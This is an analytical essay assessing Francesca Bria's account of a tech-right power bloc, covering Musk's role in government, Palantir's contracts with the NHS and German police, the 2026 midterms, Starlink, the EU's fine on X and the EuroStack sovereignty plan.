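Nobody on Bria's map had more direct power over the state in early 2025 than Musk. Trump ordered the creation of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) on the day of his inauguration. In New Left Review's *Fragile Leviathan?*, the economist Cédric Durand describes how the order turned an existing digital office into a body with access to all agencies' unclassified data and a say in federal hiring. Even Paris Marx, a long-standing critic of the industry, had not expected Musk to be so involved from day to day, as he told Nguyen (2025) in *The false narrative of a good Silicon Valley*. Musk's companies depended on federal contracts and regulators, and he now had power inside the agencies that dealt with them, which is as close to capture as anything in Bria's account.

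Musk's time in government was also short, ending in late May 2025. That November, Bria still wrote in the present tense that DOGE "deploys algorithmic models to automate budget cuts in welfare and healthcare", which she called political choices "executed without a legislature". But Congress made that year's largest cuts to health coverage and food aid, in the spending bill that Trump signed in July.

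Musk had attacked that bill, and on 5 June he and Trump fell out over it in public. Trump threatened to cut off federal contracts with Musk's companies, and Musk threatened to retire the Dragon spacecraft, which carries NASA's astronauts. *What did Musk get from Trump?* (thatnoisytrump.com, 2026), a blog post written with AI's help, includes both threats in a timeline and links to newspaper reports. Neither man carried out his threat. The episode supports Bria's argument about dependence, since the government could not easily replace the spacecraft. It fits less well with her picture of a coalition that has Musk "at its helm", because Trump could also threaten much of Musk's business.

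*What the midterms told us about Elon Musk’s political influence* (Cameron, 2026) puts Musk's 2024 spending on Trump and other Republicans at over $291 million. In May 2025 he promised to do "a lot less", but by 14 October 2026 he had given Republican causes $445.6 million, according to federal filings cited in *Elon Musk Wasted Nearly Half a Billion Dollars on Major Midterm Defeats* (Mesa, 2026). No donor had ever given as much in one election cycle. About $216 million went to his own group, America PAC, to get voters to the polls.

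After the Republicans lost, Musk told The New York Times "I'm not MAGA". Trump still called him a friend, Scribner (2026) reported in *Trump backs Elon Musk in latest MAGA breakup*. Trump also warned that people who step away don't do very well, a remark Rivera (2026) reported a day later in *Trump respondió a Elon Musk por su distanciamiento de MAGA y advirtió*. As of late November 2026, the two were on speaking terms but no longer close allies.

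### One ideology or several

The best new evidence for Bria's claim that the bloc is "ideologically coherent" came in April 2026, when Palantir posted 22 points from Karp's *The Technological Republic* on its X account, turning his opinions into company statements. Fortune (2026) put the post's views at 32 million. According to DW's *Palantir* (2026), the points include claims that Silicon Valley owes America a "moral debt", that AI weapons will replace nuclear deterrence, that the postwar disarmament of Germany and Japan "must be undone", and that Americans should resist a "vacant and hollow pluralism".

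The political scientist Cas Mudde called the manifesto "Technofascism pure!" Moynihan, in *Power without accountability*, sympathises with some of its points but objects that the government and its technology allies would answer to nobody. *Manifest technofaszyzmu?* (2026), a Polish article from OKO.press, offers the most useful interpretation for Bria's purposes. It treats the manifesto as one variant of a coherent worldview and argues that this worldview spread in two years from podcasts and posts on X to the official rhetoric of the White House.

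The variants are hard to reconcile. Gil Durán, whose book *The Nerd Reich* covers many of the same men, told Hendrix (2026) that they are a "cult of apocalyptic billionaires" who mean to end democracy and countries like the United States. That description doesn't fit Karp, who wants to rearm the country. Karp's "moral debt" also fits poorly with Thiel's escape from politics, although the two men built Palantir together. A writer in The Nation (2026) found little coherence even within single texts, and thought Andreessen's 2023 manifesto was less coherent than the Unabomber's.

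*The Reactionary International*, a later paper by the historian Forti from Bria's own project, places Musk and Thiel in a worldwide network of far-right parties, think tanks and foundations that share ideas, money and staff. This claim is more defensible because people can cooperate in this way while disagreeing about many things.

Self-interest might explain the alliance without any shared doctrine. Marx points out that Joe Biden's administration investigated technology companies over monopoly and labour practices, and that many of their leaders first backed other Republicans and turned to Trump once his nomination was certain. Durand also considers opportunism, noting that most of the billionaires at the inauguration had been outspoken supporters of Biden's side only a few years earlier. He prefers to call the shift a rupture, because within hours Trump had revoked a rule on sharing AI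 safety tests and created DOGE. But an opportunist would have wanted both measures as much as an ideologue would. Musk fits the opportunism theory less well, because he raised his spending after Trump had threatened his contracts, though he may have been paying to protect them.

The government has also used its power against AI companies. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and the Pentagon moved to label it a supply-chain risk. A private owner of infrastructure had tried to set limits, as Bria fears such owners will, but these limits would have protected citizens, and the state punished the company for them. Bria could answer that Anthropic was never part of the bloc she describes and that the administration was making room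 for suppliers that were. Even so, the case is hard to reconcile with an account in which platforms dictate to the state.

Anthropic and the tech right were by then also funding opposing sides in the midterms. Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, reports that Andreessen and his partner Horowitz gave $25 million each to Leading the Future, a group of super PACs that wants one light federal law in place of state rules. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million. Anthropic gave $40 million to a nonprofit that campaigns for binding rules on AI. Many of Trump's own voters also oppose the data centres that the tech right wants to build.

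### The midterms as a test

In her subtitle, Bria says that tech billionaires are building "a Post-Democratic America". In the elections of 3 November 2026, Trump's party lost both houses of Congress. Hashim (2026) wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that it was by some measures the Democrats' best result since Watergate. Musk had put more than $200 million into races in Texas, where Democrats won a Senate seat for the first time since 1988 and also took the governorship. The new senator, James Talarico, had campaigned against Musk's money.

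Leading the Future also did badly, losing all three competitive general-election races it entered, according to Gage, and finishing with more than $20 million unspent. It launched in 2025 with over $100 million behind it, but Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, found that it received no new donations in the third quarter of 2026.

These defeats don't prove that money no longer influences elections. Groups on the other side of the AI question outspent the tech right's by $44.4 million to $27.9 million, and in a year like this most of the losing Republicans might have lost anyway. In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a major or crucial factor, but Hashim doubts that the subject decided many votes outside local contests. A system that lets one man give $445 million is unhealthy even when he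 loses. The law professor Michael Kang told Cameron that it "demonstrates the collapse of campaign finance law".

The midterms refute the "post-democratic" claim if it means that voters can no longer remove politicians whom the billionaires support. But Bria's argument never depended on elections. A year before the midterms, she wrote that the tech right "don't need to convince voters — they need to control infrastructure". Electing a Democratic Congress does not remove Palantir's software from ICE or the Army, both of which Trump still runs.

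The record partly supports Bria. Agencies were already committing $541 million a year to Palantir under Biden, and the company kept its government business when the White House changed parties after the 2020 and 2024 elections. This strengthens her argument about dependence on the company but weakens her argument about Trump, because an authoritarian project isn't needed to explain the success of a supplier that prospers under both parties.

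Voters also had some say over the infrastructure for AI and cloud services. They voted against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures across ten states. Hashim quotes Goldman Sachs's warning that short-term moratoria could affect about 45 percent of the planned expansion in American capacity. Musk said data centres in space were "looking pretty appealing right now".

Contracts are harder for voters to change, because nobody votes on them directly. Congress can refuse to fund them, and the Army agreement wouldn't prevent that, since the government owes Palantir little under it beyond the undisclosed minimum and whatever it has already ordered. The obstacle would be replacing the systems that soldiers and immigration officers use, and neither the Army nor ICE has shown how long that would take.

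## Europe: the contracts, Musk's interventions and Bria's remedy, 2025 to 2026

A European government that wants to replace Palantir faces the same practical difficulty as the US Army, and has the further problem that its supplier answers to a foreign state. Bria and her funders conclude that Europe's digital dependence is becoming political dependence.

This could happen in several ways, and Bria tends not to distinguish between them. An owner, or the American government, can cut off a service. An American court can order a company to hand over data. Leaving a supplier can cost so much that a customer accepts terms it would otherwise refuse. And the owner of a social network can use it to help a party win an election.

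The best-known European case of a cut-off involved Microsoft, which is not one of the firms Bria concentrates on. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, had lost his Microsoft email account after Trump imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court itself. American sanctions bind every American company regardless of its owners' politics, so this danger would remain even if Thiel and Musk retired.

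### Palantir in England's health service

Bria's main British example is the Federated Data Platform, which Palantir runs for the National Health Service in England. The health secretary told Parliament that hospitals keep their information in systems that don't connect well, and that staff spend time on the phone piecing it together to manage operating theatres and waiting lists (Hansard, 2023). The platform links those systems. Bria says it cost £330 million, covers tens of millions of patient records and was "procured without meaningful public debate".

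The tender was open, at least formally. NHS England received seven bids and based 60 percent of the score on quality and 30 percent on price, according to its award notice, *Federated Data Platform and Associated Services* (2023). It valued the contract at £182 million. The £330 million is a forecast of what it might pay as use grows, and it did not commit to spending either sum.

But Palantir had a long head start. In March 2020 it offered to help build the NHS's Covid data store for free, and that December it won a two-year contract worth £23.5 million to continue, according to Prospect's *How Palantir infiltrated the state* (2025). Louis Mosley, Palantir's British head, compared the method to a magazine subscription with free first issues. Gareth Rhys Williams, the government's chief commercial officer at the time, told MPs that accepting such offers "is usually a mistake that we repent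 of later". Before the tender opened in January 2023, NHS officials were strongly encouraging hospital trusts to try Palantir's Foundry software in other projects, according to sources at the trusts in Digital Health News' *Palantir’s road to the Federated Data Platform contract* (2023).

There was a public debate, since campaigners had gone to court over the 2020 contract. Bria could more reasonably complain that the NHS had spent almost three years getting used to one bidder's product before it invited the others to bid.

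According to NHS England's *Contract explainer*, Palantir may process records only on NHS instructions and may not sell them or train AI models on them, and its staff outside the United Kingdom may not see personal data. NHS England's rules guard against misuse by Palantir, but they can't release its American parent from an order under the CLOUD Act. The parent could argue, though, that it doesn't control data that its staff outside the United Kingdom can't access.

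NHS England also planned for the possibility of leaving Palantir. It committed to three years, with options to extend by two years and then by one year twice, and it can export its data at any time. It owns the data model built for the platform, but Palantir owns Foundry, the software the platform runs on.

Those exit terms mattered in 2026, when the first three years were ending. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Rewiring the state* (2026), published on 3 June, called Palantir's role in the public sector an "unacceptable point of weakness". The committee's MPs urged ministers to use the break clause, according to Reuters' *UK lawmakers call Palantir's role in public sector an unacceptable weakness* (2026). A government review then found that changing supplier within four months would be too disruptive, according to a Financial Times report cited in Novara Media's *UK Government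 to Extend Palantir’s NHS Contract by Two Years* (2026).

On 16 November the health minister James Frith told MPs that Palantir would stay until 2029. Ministers took the two-year option in its contract and gave up the two single years after it. A new tender will start in the second half of 2027 and should take 18 months. Frith called the extension "a bridge, not the destination" and warned against "over-dependence", according to Stan (2026), in *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now*. Campaigners disagreed about whether they had won. Good Law Project (2026) used the headline *WIN*, while Hegarty (2026), in *Government announces FDP contract to end in 2029*, objected that ministers could have ended the contract and had chosen to continue it. Frith didn't say whether Palantir may bid again.

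This is good evidence for Bria's argument about how hard it is to switch, because a government with a legal right to leave, and under pressure from its own MPs to do so, decided that it couldn't leave in time. The government is partly to blame, however. If a tender takes 18 months, ministers needed to start one by September 2025 to have a replacement ready for March 2027, a deadline they had known since they signed. The dependence is also not "irreversible", which is what Bria predicts in her long read that such arrangements will become. In the same piece, quoted by (Roughly) Daily, she complains that the government had to pay the consultants KPMG £8 million to encourage hospitals to adopt the platform, and hospitals that need encouragement to start using a product don't yet depend on it.

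Bria also mentions a "£1.5 billion defense partnership" that "binds Britain" to Palantir. The £1.5 billion was the amount Palantir planned to invest in Britain when the government announced the partnership in September 2025. The possible military work was worth up to £750 million over five years.

### Palantir in German police forces

Hesse was the first German state to buy Palantir's police software, Gotham, which searches across separate police databases for links between people, places and events. Bavaria, North Rhine-Westphalia and Baden-Württemberg also chose Palantir, and FES Future of Work's *Re:publica and The Authoritarian Stack* (2026) still listed all four as customers in May 2026.

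Germany's highest court, the Federal Constitutional Court, had by then set limits on such software. On 16 February 2023 it ruled against the laws that allowed automated data analysis in Hesse and Hamburg (*Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis*, 2023). It struck down Hamburg's provision at once and gave Hesse until 30 September to amend its own. Police may use such analysis to prevent crime only where there is an "identifiable danger", according to DW's *German court says police use of crime data tech 'unlawful'* (2023). State parliaments must themselves limit which data the police may use and how they may process it, and must ensure that the police document their rules so that data protection officers can check them.

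The judges allowed the software but asked for a tighter law. Bäuerle (2026) points out in *Neues Spiel, neues Glück* that they had done much the same in almost three dozen earlier cases about the information powers of security agencies. The federal and state governments responded with many new laws. By September 2026, complaints against two of them were pending before the court.

Baden-Württemberg's police signed a contract worth about €25 million in spring 2025, before the state had a law that let them use the software. The state parliament passed one that November. Legislators are under pressure to approve such a law when the money is already committed, which is the kind of influence Bria worries about. But her claim that none of these European decisions "provoked real debate" is wrong for Germany, where they led to a constitutional judgment and a long argument within Baden-Württemberg's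 governing coalition.

How much the supplier's nationality matters is also unclear. Ruschemeier and Mühlhoff (2026), in *Ein neues Betriebssystem des Staates*, argue that the sovereignty problem arises wherever the supplier comes from. Proprietary software changes how the police work, and it can remove delays and paperwork that check police power. This is a more careful version of what Bria calls "ideological seepage", her idea that Palantir and Anduril export their owners' worldview along with their products. An officer who runs a search in Gotham may well stop asking a colleague in another department for permission, without adopting Karp's opinions.

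Ulrich Kelber, Germany's former data protection commissioner, writes in *Gläserne Bürger:innen, abhängiger Staat* (2026) that power is passing from citizens to the state, and from the state to private companies, at worst companies outside Europe. He wants open systems that independent experts can inspect and that are subject only to European law. A European replacement for Gotham could return some power from the company to the state. It would not help citizens whose records the police search, and could leave them worse off if it worked better than Gotham.

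Police forces still have a practical reason to buy from Palantir, because their own systems have grown over many years and work badly together. *Palantir und digitale Souveränität* (Esposito and Egbert, 2026) describes a dilemma between modernising quickly with a finished product and avoiding a new dependence. Choosing the European alternative would mean building it first.

### Anduril and Rheinmetall

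Bria writes that a joint venture between Anduril and the German arms maker Rheinmetall "promises to deploy autonomous drone swarms across NATO". In June 2025 the two companies announced a partnership to develop European versions of Anduril's uncrewed fighter, Fury, and its Barracuda family of cheap cruise missiles, and to explore making rocket motors. This was a plan to develop weapons and find buyers for them, and FES still described it as drone development in May 2026. The partnership is not yet evidence that any European army depends on Anduril.

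Bria remarks that the German variants "still run on Californian code". A factory in Germany gives Berlin jobs and spare parts, but if only Anduril can change the software, Berlin still needs the company whenever an enemy learns to jam the variants. Whether only Anduril can change it depends on who holds the source code and the right to modify it, and Bria doesn't cite the terms.

Buying from a German company wouldn't necessarily keep Thiel out either. He has invested in two German drone makers, Quantum Systems and Stark.

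### Starlink in Italy and Ukraine

Italy is the weakest of Bria's European cases. In her article for the Rosa Luxemburg Foundation, she says that Italy "has quietly signed contracts" to integrate Starlink terminals into military and emergency networks. In the long read, released the same month, she says only that Italian defence officials "moved to integrate" Starlink. A Le Monde diplomatique article that also appears to be hers, reposted by Middle East Panorama (2025), says that defence chiefs "plan to entrust" encrypted communications to it. The three accounts differ on how far Italy had gone, and she names no contract, date or ministry.

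Italy had been negotiating with SpaceX. After press reports of a €1.5 billion deal in January 2025, Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni's office said it had signed no contract and concluded no agreement with the company. Meloni defended the idea a few days later, saying there was no public alternative. By spring the talks had stalled, and no signed agreement of this kind has come to light since. A ministry could have bought some terminals without much publicity, but that would be much less significant than handing over the army's communications.

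Meloni's argument supports Bria's wider case better than the supposed contracts do. The EU's planned satellite network, IRIS², won't be fully in service before about 2030, so a government that currently needs secure satellite internet has few options.

Bria says Musk can decide "whether Ukraine goes dark on the battlefield", and he has used some of that power. In September 2022 he refused a Ukrainian request to extend Starlink coverage to Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet. Reuters reported in 2025 that he had also ordered engineers to cut coverage around Kherson during a Ukrainian offensive in autumn 2022, which SpaceX disputed. Musk wrote in March 2025 that Ukraine's front line would collapse if he turned Starlink off, but added that he would never do it.

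American negotiators also raised the possibility of cutting Ukraine off from Starlink while pressing it for a minerals deal in February 2025, according to Reuters, though Musk denied it. A year later, SpaceX blocked unregistered terminals at Ukraine's request, which cut off Russian units that had been using smuggled ones. That decision helped Ukraine, but it depended just as much on the company's cooperation.

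### Musk, the AfD and the fine on X

Musk intervened in German politics in ways that had little to do with contracts. In December 2024 he wrote on X that "only the AfD can save Germany", referring to Alternative für Deutschland, a far-right party that German domestic intelligence was monitoring for suspected extremism. He then wrote a newspaper article, held a live conversation on X with the party's leader, Alice Weidel, and appeared by video at a party rally.

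The AfD won 20.8 percent in February 2025, double its share in 2021. But it was already polling at around 19 percent before Musk's endorsement, so he can't have moved many votes, unless he prevented a decline. An endorsement by a foreign billionaire is also legal and visible. It would be more serious if X had secretly shown users more pro-AfD posts, and outsiders can't check whether it did without data from the company.

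On 5 December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission found that X's paid blue check marks misled users, that its archive of advertisements was inadequate and that it obstructed researchers who wanted public data. The Commission did not rule on the AfD or on Musk's opinions.

The American government still treated the fine as censorship. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called it an attack on all American technology platforms and on the American people, and Musk called for the EU's abolition. Later that month the State Department barred Thierry Breton, the former commissioner most closely associated with the law, and four European campaigners against online hate and disinformation from entering the United States.

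This is the best evidence that Washington will use its power to defend American platforms, as Bria warned before the fine. According to FES Future of Work's account of her position, the case for European action had become more urgent by May 2026 because the American government was openly supporting illiberal forces in Europe "in tandem with US tech actors". Yet the Commission still imposed the fine. The fine could have been as high as 6 percent of worldwide turnover, and nobody outside the Commission can say whether fear of Trump kept it down.

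### EuroStack and its price

Bria's remedy is EuroStack, which would build European capacity at every layer, from raw materials to AI. Her February 2025 report proposed that public bodies buy more from European suppliers, to give them a dependable customer, and called for a new technology fund starting with €10 billion. Open standards would let a hospital change one supplier without rebuilding everything else. The report estimated that EuroStack would cost about €300 billion over ten years, from public and private sources.

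Supporters don't propose to make everything in Europe, and the project's own page with FES calls full autonomy "not realistic". No country has it, since even American chip designers need factories in Taiwan and machines from the Netherlands. *Digital Sovereignty Is About Power, Not Self-Sufficiency* (Alemanno, 2026) defines the goal as the ability to choose one's dependencies and shape their terms. Under this definition, a city could keep renting American servers if it could move its data elsewhere within a reasonable time.

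The Chamber of Progress, a lobby group whose backers have included large American technology companies, estimated that EuroStack would cost more than €5 trillion. That figure is for replacing practically everything Europe gets from American technology, which Bria doesn't ask for. But her figure may well be too low. It works out at €30 billion a year for all the layers together, while Microsoft alone planned to spend about $80 billion on data centres in its 2025 financial year. Bria's budget could pay for a reserve of European capacity and perhaps a few strong companies, but it could not match the American clouds.

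The objection about growth doesn't depend on the total. If a European service is more expensive or worse, every company and hospital that has to use it becomes a little less productive, which strengthens Bratton's case for spreading AI quickly, whoever owns it. Bria's supporters can answer that governments buy software anyway and that American firms also grew through government contracts. That is a fair answer where European products are already nearly as good. For advanced chips and the best AI models, a "buy European" rule would mean years of paying more for less, and the supporters should say how much they would accept as the price of insurance.

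The plan is easiest to carry out near the top of the stack. The German state of Schleswig-Holstein moved more than 40,000 mailboxes from Microsoft to open-source software in 2025. A chip factory, by contrast, takes years to build and needs customers to commit before it opens. A government that started with office software and data formats could reduce the cost of switching fairly soon, but its chip supply could still be cut off.

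### What Brussels took up

The European Commission presented a Tech Sovereignty Package in early June 2026. Adshead (2026) reports in *EU unveils full-stack sovereignty package to build Euro tech muscle* that it covers chips, cloud computing and energy and aims to reduce dependence on American and Chinese suppliers. Digitalic's *L'Europa vuole liberarsi dalle Big Tech* (2026) lists the package's main parts as a Cloud and AI Development Act, a second Chips Act and measures on open-source software. Federica Meta (2026) reports in *Sovranità tecnologica, Virkkunen* that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, called the aim strategic independence, not isolationism.

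The Commission and Bria therefore agree that the layers need to be planned together, that open source is part of the answer, and that Europe should keep trading. The two acts are still proposals and will not bind anyone until the European Parliament and the member states agree on them, which usually takes well over a year.

The package also could not settle where €300 billion would come from. The EU's next long-term budget begins in 2028 and needs the consent of every member state. Public control, Bria's main political concern, is also unsettled. She wants clouds, chips and identity systems "built to serve citizens and democracy, not oligarchs", and a European billionaire's data centre would not obviously meet that test. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the AI Act, wants any push for sovereignty to include environmental limits and democratic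 control of infrastructure. The EU still has to decide who will control the data, energy and infrastructure, according to the headline of *L'Ue vuole sovranità tecnologica, ma deve decidere chi controlla dati* (Bini, 2026).

### Attention and influence

The map quickly found an audience. FES reports widespread coverage in many European countries, and it paid for German, French and Spanish versions of the website. Some writers adopted Bria's conclusions unchanged. Scoop's *Peter Thiel And His European Allies*, for example, cites her and states that Palantir's software has effectively become the operating system for large parts of the American military. FES's March 2026 visit to Berlin ministries included a round table with civil society groups, and on 19 May Bria presented the findings at re:publica.

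None of this shows that the project changed any decision. FES describes in general terms whom it met, but names no law, contract or budget that changed as a result. British campaigners had been fighting Palantir's NHS work since 2020, and the German court ruled more than two years before the map existed.

EuroStack is more likely to have had influence. The Berggruen Institute's *Collana dei Tre Oci* says more than 250 companies, the European Parliament and EU member states now back it. That support may have helped the Commission go further in June 2026 than it otherwise would have. But Commission president Ursula von der Leyen had asked Virkkunen for a Cloud and AI Development Act in September 2024, five months before Bria's report and more than a year before the map.
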